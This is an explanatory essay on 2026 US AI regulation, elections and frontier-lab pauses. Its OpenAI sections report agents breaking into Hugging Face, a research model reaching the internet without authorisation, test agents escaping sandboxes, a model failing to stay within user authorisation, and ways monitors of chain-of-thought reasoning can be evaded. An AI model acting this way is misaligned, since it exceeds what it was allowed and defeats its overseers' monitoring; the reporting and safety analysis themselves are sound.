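Use of AI and support for regulating it have also risen together. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of adults had used at least one major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of Quinnipiac respondents who said there was "not enough" regulation rose by five points. Something else, such as fear for jobs, may have raised support while greater use limited the increase. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to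 70 per cent in eleven months.

None of these questions involved giving anything up. A subscriber who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o could also have told a pollster, without contradicting themselves, that the government should regulate AI more. The polls are therefore good evidence that familiarity with AI doesn't make people oppose regulating AI companies, but weak evidence about how people would react to losing a product they use every day.

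### Why large majorities produce few laws

Voters call AI pressing when pollsters ask about it alone, but rank it lower when it competes with other issues. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77 per cent told Fox News in May 2026 that it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. In Pew's survey, AI came eleventh of sixteen issues, at 44 per cent, far behind the economy at 84 per cent. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1 per cent of voters named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. A member of Congress who ignores a 74 per cent majority may lose very few votes if those people vote based on prices.

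Voters also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, reported in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28 per cent said the technology industry itself should oversee AI, 26 per cent chose state governments, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Eight in ten wanted careful development, but no choice of overseer had the support of even a third. When Annenberg offered only two choices, 52 per cent preferred the federal government to lead, 15 per cent preferred the states, and a third weren't sure.

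The parties may also be diverging on AI. In 2025, half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to a Pew survey cited in Blaze Media's *The divisive issue that could decide the midterms* (2026). By October 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast. Pew found that 54 per cent of people backing Democratic candidates called AI very important to their vote, compared with 34 per cent of those backing Republicans. The questions differ, so the results don't measure a trend precisely, but a growing gap would make it harder to pass a law with votes from both parties.

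A federal bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and then avoid a presidential veto. Opponents, including companies, can stop a bill by winning at any one of these stages.

By contrast, opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI, is strong and specific. The Annenberg survey found that opposition to a new one nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent between early spring and summer, and it rose by about as much among the 1,241 people who answered both times. Towns can reject a data centre without waiting for the Senate to act. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a tally in The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. Other tallies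 differ, and some of the measures were only advisory.

Congress can't infer much from these votes about what the public thinks of frontier models. In Quinnipiac's poll, 72 per cent of those who opposed a local data centre gave electricity costs as a reason and 64 per cent gave water use. A developer could satisfy both objections by building its own power station in another state and training the same model there.

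### Attempts to override state laws

While Congress passed no broad AI law, states wrote their own AI laws, and the main federal dispute became whether to preempt them, meaning to override them with federal law. In May 2025, House Republicans passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years.

The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1, 2025, in a vote that Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) gives as 99 to 1. The senators were less united than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. The senators had rejected an override that offered no federal rules in return, and many might have accepted one that did.

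President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order in December 2025 that told federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws and to consider withholding money from states that kept them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino et al., 2026) describes opposition from both parties, including from Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, who argued that an executive order can't block states. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to review state laws, but the review was still stalled in the spring, after that deadline had passed, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In March 2026, the White House also published a four-page framework of nonbinding recommendations for national rules.

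In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft bill that would stop states from regulating how companies build AI systems for three years, though states could still regulate how people use them. In exchange, developers that had trained the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish safety plans and undergo independent audits every six months. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the auditing requirements and the limits on state regulation would expire together unless Congress renewed them. One safety group objected that the plan did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

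The override had shrunk from ten years to three in about a year. Its supporters mainly argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down, which would justify an override of either length, or a permanent one. The three-year term probably reflects what a Democratic co-author could accept. Three years is a long time in this field, roughly the interval between GPT-4 and Claude Mythos Preview. While the override lasted, a state that saw a new danger in how companies train models would have to wait for Congress to act.

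### Campaign money on both sides

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on the 2026 elections, and both drew much of their money from the AI industry. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million Public First Action raised. The spending and results below come from a Bloomberg article that NDTV Profit republished as *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which appeared before officials had called two of Leading the Future's races.

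| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Best-known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic; Dario Amodei |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| New York primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

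Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Its most notable win was the defeat of Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June. But Public First spent almost twice as much on that race and lost, so money alone can't explain the result.

The victory over Bores may have hurt Leading the Future. Brockman later withdrew a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested. Both networks then mostly avoided close general elections. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the two had spent $50.7 million on primaries and that only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections.

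Donations don't guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winner of Florida's race for governor, who then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. Donors can still benefit from access to a legislator, especially if they only want to weaken or delay a bill.

### Trump's refusal to slow down and the White House accord

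In September 2026, as company leaders called for slower AI development, Trump refused to restrict it and called warnings about AI a "hoax". The Associated Press quoted him promising never to "stifle" the technology. He argued mainly that China would otherwise overtake the United States. CBS News' *Data center boom puts Republicans in a bind before midterm elections* (2026) reported that he made the same argument for data centres at an Ohio rally, saying "They'll go to China" if Americans turned them away.

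On September 29, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety. The accord isn't legally binding.

Anthropic had already promised outside reviews of some of its risk reports, so signing the accord required little more of it. The accord may have required more of companies without such arrangements. An independent auditor could in principle discover a broken promise, but its effectiveness would depend largely on what it could see and publish.

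The signing came exactly five weeks before the midterm elections. AP-NORC's October poll found that 67 per cent of adults disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, so he had a reason to look active without accepting a law. Company leaders had also just spent weeks asking for joint limits, and the accord could have been a response to them. The election is a plausible reason for the date, but there is no direct evidence that anyone chose the date because of it.

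### How much AI mattered in the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Several winners had campaigned against data centres, including Sherrod Brown in Ohio's Senate race and Gina Hinojosa, the new governor of Texas. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the result as a warning to politicians who side with the AI industry.

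The strongest figure for that reading comes from an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. That makes 56 per cent, compared with fewer than 1 per cent who had put AI and data centres first in the New York Times poll. Both results can be true, because a voter can call several issues major factors but can name only one as the most important. Someone who was always going to vote Democratic because of prices could truthfully have told NBC that data centres were a major factor.

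To find out whether AI changed the result, researchers would need to know how the same people would have voted without the issue. A YouGov/Economist poll described in Mother Jones' *Voters near data centers are ditching the GOP in droves* (2026) comes closest. Between May and October, support for the Democrats rose from 54 to 61 per cent among people living within about a mile of a data centre, and from 53 to 55 per cent nationally. The same subtraction that economists used for Italy's ChatGPT block gives:

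extra movement near data centres = (61 − 54) − (55 − 53) = 5 points

A five-point swing could decide a close race, but the estimate is uncertain. Few people in a national sample live that close to a data centre, so chance alone could produce much of the difference. Those people may also have had other reasons to turn against Republicans that other voters didn't share, such as higher electricity bills or a weaker local economy.

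Ordinary economic discontent explains much of the national result. CBS News (2026) found in its exit polls that voters who thought the economy was bad backed the Democrats, and described the election as a referendum on Trump. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. In some races the issue gave voters little basis for choosing between the candidates, because both proposed restrictions. Ohio's Republican candidate for governor, Vivek Ramaswamy, promised to halt approvals of new data centres on his first day, while his Democratic opponent proposed only a conditional moratorium.

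The evidence that AI policy, as distinct from data centres, decided any general election is therefore weak, but politicians may act as if it did. Alex Jacquez, who advised President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of industry money. If enough members think this way, Congress may pass AI laws even if voters were mostly thinking about petrol prices.

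### What Congress is considering

The new Congress meets in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes several plans that were under way by December 1.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she sponsored with Obernolte. The new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would require companies to report more safety incidents. It would also add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, the subject of new proposals from OpenAI and Anthropic in November. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

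More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus to draft bills and advise Congress after serious incidents. House Democrats are arguing about whether to create a special committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose it because it would take subjects away from their committees. The dispute could divide supporters of an AI bill and delay it.

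The outgoing Congress may act sooner on chip exports. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding export controls to the annual defence bill, and one proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Such controls would not limit American developers, but they could weaken Trump's argument that any American slowdown would give China the lead.

The election made a federal safety law easier to pass but didn't give Democrats enough votes to pass one alone.

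| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Votes needed from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

These numbers hold only if every member votes and no Democrat defects. A moderate bill could realistically win four Republican senators, but eleven would be hard to find for anything Trump actively opposes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he opposes broad restrictions on AI development. A law in 2027 would therefore probably need his consent or have to be attached to a bill he doesn't want to veto.

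### Two readings of public distrust

Public distrust may make restriction easier. The local votes on data centres fit this reading. So does the reversal by Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, who had wanted his state to be the centre of AI development but then paused permits for data centres. He lost anyway, after Hinojosa called it a pause "in name only".

On the other reading, distrust leads companies to seek mild federal rules before harsher ones arrive. By May 2026, large technology firms were increasingly lobbying for national standards that would override state laws. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a policy group, said that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets", because states keep passing differing laws. If he is right, state legislation gives the companies their own deadline for securing national standards.

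Both readings can be true, since a company has more reason to accept a mild law when it expects a strict one. They differ on how a company would respond to a bill with the safety duties but not the override. A company that mainly wants protection from state laws should lose interest, while one that mainly wants the safety rules should keep supporting the bill. Trahan's rewrite comes close to this test because it would leave stricter state laws in place.

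### David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks, a technology investor who was Trump's AI adviser, thinks Anthropic's warnings serve its own business. Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of its regulation and uses it for its own benefit, often to keep out competitors. *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of the idea.

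Freedom Bunker (2026), a website whose account sides with Sacks, traces the accusation over eighteen months. In May 2025, Sacks said Amodei sensationalised legitimate concerns, and suggested there was "an agenda". In October 2025, he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026, he attacked a proposal for a body to test models before release, calling it a "DMV for AI" after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. When Amodei published new proposals for legislation on November 30, 2026, Sacks wrote, "The regulatory capture could not be more obvious".

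He is right that a fixed compliance cost burdens small companies more than large ones. If an audit cost every developer $10 million a year (an invented figure), a company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of its revenue on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend half. The start-up might have to close or sell itself to the larger company.

Anthropic replies that the legislation it has supported exempts smaller developers. An exemption like the one in the June 2026 draft would spare that start-up the cost of the audit. For a company at the $500 million threshold, the audit would cost 2 per cent of revenue, which is burdensome but not prohibitive. The exemption wouldn't help a new competitor that grows past the threshold, and it wouldn't reduce delays in testing, Sacks's other complaint.

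Amodei's position on state laws is a better reply to the charge of regulatory capture. A company trying to capture its regulator would normally prefer a single federal regulator and no state regulation. Amodei publicly opposed the moratorium on state AI laws in June 2025, a month before the Senate vote. In his November 2026 essay, he wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes the passage and agrees with it for frontier models, though he would accept federal override on ordinary questions such as labelling AI content. Amodei also wrote that obeying an AI law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits, a protection that a self-interested company would normally seek.

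This reply isn't conclusive, because differing state laws can also be harder for small companies to follow than for large ones. Sacks answered that Anthropic's lobbyists were asking for something different from what Amodei wrote, but he gave no example in the quoted post. If he is right, the difference should show in the bills Anthropic supports or tries to amend in 2027.

Even proof of a selfish motive wouldn't settle whether the dangers are real. In 2025, Sacks called job losses and loss of control "legitimate things to worry about" but disputed how severe and close they were. The trial of laboratory novices gives him some support on biological weapons, while the outside tests of Mythos support Anthropic on hacking.

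## OpenAI's proposed capability limits and its 2026 pauses

Eight days before Sacks accused Amodei of regulatory capture, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to exceed certain levels of capability until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. His proposal had no date. OpenAI had already paused some of its own training twice in 2026, which provides some evidence of how it decides when to continue.

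### What the proposal left open

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would stay below the first limit until they reached a "concrete milestone" in monitoring. His example was a successor to OpenAI's current monitoring method, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). He wanted there to eventually be a series of limits.

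He thought this was urgent because AI systems might soon discover better ways to train their successors. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports his warning that a rush of advances in pretraining could come "as soon as 2027", faster than monitoring was likely to improve. His reason for acting is technical, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence for it.

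Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed the idea on November 30, the day Amodei published his own proposals for legislation. In an essay on OpenAI's website, they argued for limits on how smart AI becomes relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-behaved system if nobody could understand it. They also wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The test for the first threshold would focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

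OpenAI already had its own condition-based limits. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field is released. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI decides whether the safeguards are sufficient. The new proposal would add a shared measurement and apply to competitors.

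Pachocki didn't say where the first limit should be or when it should start. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that he also left open how to measure the monitoring milestone and who would verify it. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that a week later, Altman and Brockman still hadn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed it, or what would happen if a developer didn't.

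The role of government was also unclear. On September 6, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (2026) called for "widely mandated safety bars" and suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. In November, Altman linked the perplexity proposal to the voluntary White House accord, according to NDTV Profit's *'Perplexity': Open AI's Chief Scientist Suggests Metric To Identify AI Development Limits* (2026). A binding limit would conflict with the administration's usual argument about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made that argument in September, saying "We can't pause," according to *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026).

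The proposal came nineteen days after the midterms. The September essay shows that the election didn't give Pachocki the idea, though it may have influenced when he published it. Alex Bores, whose primary campaign Brockman's political network had opposed, raised a different suspicion, writing in a post quoted by Curi and colleagues that technology companies often say one thing while "paying their lobbyists" to do the opposite. The bills that OpenAI supports in 2027 will be better evidence of what it wants than the essay Pachocki signed.

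### How perplexity works

A language model reads text one token at a time. Before each token, it gives every possible next token a probability. To score the model, researchers take the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, calculate the negative logarithm, and average the results over the whole text. This average is called the loss. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss:

average loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

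perplexity = e^(average loss)

Suppose a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, which average 1.46, and the perplexity is about 4.3. This is the same uncertainty as a choice between 4.3 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. An average loss of 1.80 gives a perplexity of about 6.05, and a loss of 1.70 gives about 5.47. Any fall of 0.1 in the loss lowers the perplexity by nearly 10 per cent.

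OpenAI published the loss, which it calls log-perplexity. The second column of the table converts its figures to perplexity, assuming it used natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI observed or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 could benefit from reasoning in steps |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Major new abilities in hacking and mathematics |
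| 0.76 | 2.14 | A model began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Further new abilities, of unknown kinds |

Perplexity has an advantage over ordinary tests, which stop being useful once models answer nearly every question correctly. It also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because developers keep getting better models from the same number of chips. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a comment making this second point by a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity.

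But no one can tell from the score where the danger begins. Pachocki conceded that it was hard to predict which abilities would appear at which level. OpenAI expects something new to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, but it doesn't know what and may not be testing for it. This could justify caution as models approach that range, but it doesn't show that 0.70 is a better limit than 0.73.

Perplexity also offers no obvious way to make the comparison between AI and people that Altman and Brockman's first principle requires. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat people at predicting the next token, though those models were clearly less capable than people at most other things.

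### Why the scores are hard to compare and check

Companies divide text into tokens differently, which alone can change the score. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total loss of 700. If one company's system divides the document into 1,000 tokens and the other's divides it into 900 longer ones, the average losses are 0.70 and 0.78. On OpenAI's scale, the first model would be about to gain unknown abilities, while the second wouldn't yet have reached the level at which the mathematical results began.

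Researchers can fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. Choosing the test text is a harder problem. A model trained on a lot of computer code will predict code better than one trained mostly on novels, and a model whose training data included the test text may have memorised it. Microsoft's head of AI said that companies' scores aren't directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

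Pachocki himself listed the comparison problem, along with others that Mint's *Explained* reproduces. One is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable. As models approach that score, he expects smaller improvements in it to mean larger gains in ability. Small measurement errors would therefore matter more as models became more capable.

Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. It measures how well the pretrained model guesses the next token. When developers later teach the model to work through a problem before answering, it can solve much harder problems, but the underlying model's perplexity stays the same. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which came out almost three years earlier. A limit agreed in 2023 and set slightly below GPT-4's score would have allowed most of the progress OpenAI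 made before 2026. A developer close to a perplexity limit could spend more on the later stages of training, which the limit doesn't measure.

Outsiders can't check the scores OpenAI published. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the company measured them on a fixed collection of its own code that it had kept out of training. Repeating the measurement would require that code and the models as they were before the later stages of training. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is partly an artefact of the measurement.

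OpenAI has a good reason not to publish the test code, because models would then learn it. An auditor inside the company could still run the test without releasing anything. OpenAI published the scores even though they show competitors how its pretraining is progressing. This is some evidence that Pachocki is sincere about shared measurements, although publishing a curve is a much smaller sacrifice than obeying a limit.

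### What it means to monitor a model

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that reading these steps can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only what the model does. Another AI system usually reads the steps, because the models write too much for people to read.

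In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues proposed several ways to measure how well monitoring a model's reasoning works. In one kind of test, researchers change a task, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell from the model's reasoning that the change affected its answer. The paper reported that monitoring worked well on the models of the time but might become less reliable with different training methods or larger models.

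OpenAI tries to protect the method by judging a model's results without rewarding or punishing its reasoning. If trainers punished a model for writing down a plan to cheat, it might learn to cheat without writing the plan down.

By September 2026, OpenAI's tests indicated that its ability to rely on the method was "progressively diminishing", Pachocki wrote. He gave three causes. First, models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Trainers have to supervise those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. Second, models are getting better at controlling their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining lets them do more without writing down any reasoning. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on GPT-6 Astra's system card, monitoring works substantially less well on that model than on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

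This evidence comes from OpenAI, and Pachocki's essay contains no figures. The claim is still fairly credible because a company gains little by admitting that its main method of checking its models is getting worse. The admission does support OpenAI's case for limits on all developers, but Pachocki also used it to argue that none of them, including OpenAI, could responsibly continue at full speed for much longer.

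Because of the third cause, perplexity is more closely related to monitorability than critics of the metric might expect. Perplexity doesn't measure what a model gains by reasoning in writing, but monitors can read that reasoning. It does measure improvements in pretraining, which let a model do more without writing out its reasoning. A limit on perplexity could therefore restrict the progress that is hardest to monitor. This argument is weaker if models learn to write misleading reasoning, because monitors would then miss some of the gains from reasoning too.

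### The three delays of 2026

OpenAI had stopped or delayed work on its most capable models several times before it proposed the limits.

| What OpenAI stopped | Trigger | How long | Stated condition for continuing | Published pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on models meant for release (August) | Agents' break-in at Hugging Face; signs that Astra had critical cyber abilities | Two weeks | Stronger security and wider monitoring | No |
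| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run (August) | The same | Until August 28 | "More evidence of alignment" | No |
| Training and internal use of its most capable models (September) | A research model's unauthorised internet access | 11 days, until October 1 | Confidence in additional safeguards | No |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | Internal tests in which it didn't reliably stay within its instructions | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra in November | None known | No |

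Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. In August, OpenAI paused only this stage, and only for the latest models it meant to release. The work it restarted on October 1 was also reinforcement learning, along with internal use of the models. A perplexity limit would restrict pretraining instead, so the pauses are evidence that OpenAI will stop some work for safety, but not that it would accept the limit it proposed.

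### The August pause

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then let each kind of work resume after checking it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week training pause on August 18 and said the company had used it to secure and test its research environments and expand its monitoring.

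OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Experts told Fortune that investigating the break-in had probably used computing power worth between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI continued its work on customer products and other research, so the pause cost less than a complete stop would have.

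Two weeks could be how long the repairs took or a round number OpenAI chose in advance. The larger training run is a clearer example of a condition-based limit, because OpenAI said it first wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller experiments. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI restarted the run on August 28. The company hadn't said how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the experiments had gone well or OpenAI had become impatient.

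### The September pause

On September 20, a research model in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error and consulted an outside chatbot. According to Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026), the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the automatic stop that OpenAI expected didn't happen, and the company took about two and a half hours to halt the run.

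In August, OpenAI had said that for the most serious alerts, staff should halt the activity if they couldn't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. It isn't clear whether this alert was one of them. Either way, the monitoring had worked, but the company had still been slow to act. Better monitorability, the condition that Altman and Brockman proposed for the first threshold, wouldn't have fixed that delay.

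The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026) that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws, escaped their isolated environments and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming training.

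This makes a technical explanation for the pause's length plausible. Eleven days is also an unlikely length to choose in advance. Training resumed two days after the White House accord, but OpenAI didn't announce this for another 22 days, until October 23, so it is very unlikely to have chosen the date for publicity.

Outsiders could confirm part of the security work. OpenAI's agents had found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and its maintainers released corrected versions and published a record of it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. One of these could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that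 affected its working safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't verified this.

OpenAI also replaced the pause with a new restriction, which it described as training without live internet access. Models now practise on stored copies of web pages. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that this will continue until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", and that OpenAI didn't explain what improvements it would need. This is another limit that depends on a condition but has no date or published standard for meeting it.

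Altman and Brockman later wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". This is believable because a developer can't recover eleven days of work while its competitors continue. Still, the loss was small enough for OpenAI to accept alone. A shared limit that lasted a year would require each company to give up far more, which is why OpenAI wants its rivals to accept the same one.

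### From GPT-6.1 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the company had dropped the plan because the model didn't reliably stay within what users had authorised it to do. That fault is a good technical reason to withhold a model that can act on its own. Customers would also notice it, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to withhold the model too.

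GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as cheaper and better for professional work than GPT-6 Astra, released in September. OpenAI cut the price by 20 per cent and claimed the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of such work at 5 per cent of the cost. These claims show why OpenAI wouldn't have wanted to wait long after shelving an earlier model.

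OpenAI also classified the new model as more dangerous. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says the model reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and was the first public OpenAI model rated High for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Its framework allowed the company to release such a model once it judged the safeguards sufficient.

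OpenAI may have fixed the fault that made it shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, added controls that made the fault less dangerous, or decided to tolerate it. Running the same tests on both models and comparing the results with a pass mark chosen beforehand would show which it did. A company that chooses the pass mark after seeing the results can make almost any release look like the end of a technical delay.

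### Whether a limit without a date is less political

A condition-based limit has a technical advantage over a fixed waiting period because its length can change with the facts. It also gives developers a reason to pay for monitoring research, much as the 1970 emission limits gave carmakers a reason to work on catalysts.

But whoever chooses the threshold also helps to choose when the limit takes effect:

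time until the limit applies = (current score − threshold) ÷ yearly fall in the score

Suppose the best model has a log-perplexity of 0.76 and the score falls by a hypothetical 0.06 a year. A threshold of 0.70 would stop development after a year, and a threshold of 0.73 would stop it after six months. If progress became twice as fast, development would stop in half the time. A stopping date set by this formula changes with the rate of progress, unlike a calendar deadline, but OpenAI's data don't determine which threshold to use.

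The condition for continuing involves a similar choice. Suppose AI agents attempt 10,000 seriously harmful actions in a year. A monitor that catches 99 per cent would miss 100, and one that catches 99.9 per cent would miss ten. Engineers can try to measure those rates, although Pachocki expects this to become harder as models get better at recognising when someone is testing them. But engineers can't determine from the rates how many misses people should accept in return for faster medical research or a lead over China. Altman and Brockman acknowledged part of this when they wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

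The proposal would therefore move much of the political choice from the date to the threshold and the pass mark. That could still be an improvement, because people would have to argue about how much risk to accept instead of whether to choose sixty days or ninety. The proposal would be easier to trust if developers set both numbers before testing their models and let someone else run the tests, neither of which OpenAI did in its own pauses.

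The choice of threshold also has commercial consequences. A limit just beyond the best existing model would stop the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. According to Hindustan Times, no comparable scores from other developers are available, so outsiders can't tell whether a threshold of 0.70 would stop OpenAI or a competitor first.

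## Anthropic's waiting periods and its six-week training delay

On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei called for a law that would make frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic would voluntarily start with a 14-day wait. It had also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of development, from November to January. OpenAI's proposed limits, which Altman and Brockman endorsed the same day, depended on a score and had no dates.

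The waiting periods are a response to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors that then do the same. Amodei compared a waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which keeps the reaction from speeding up out of control.

### An extra year or two

Amodei had first called for a slowdown on September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote his argument that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He was describing how much time would help, not adding up how long particular safety projects would take, and his upper figure is double his lower one.

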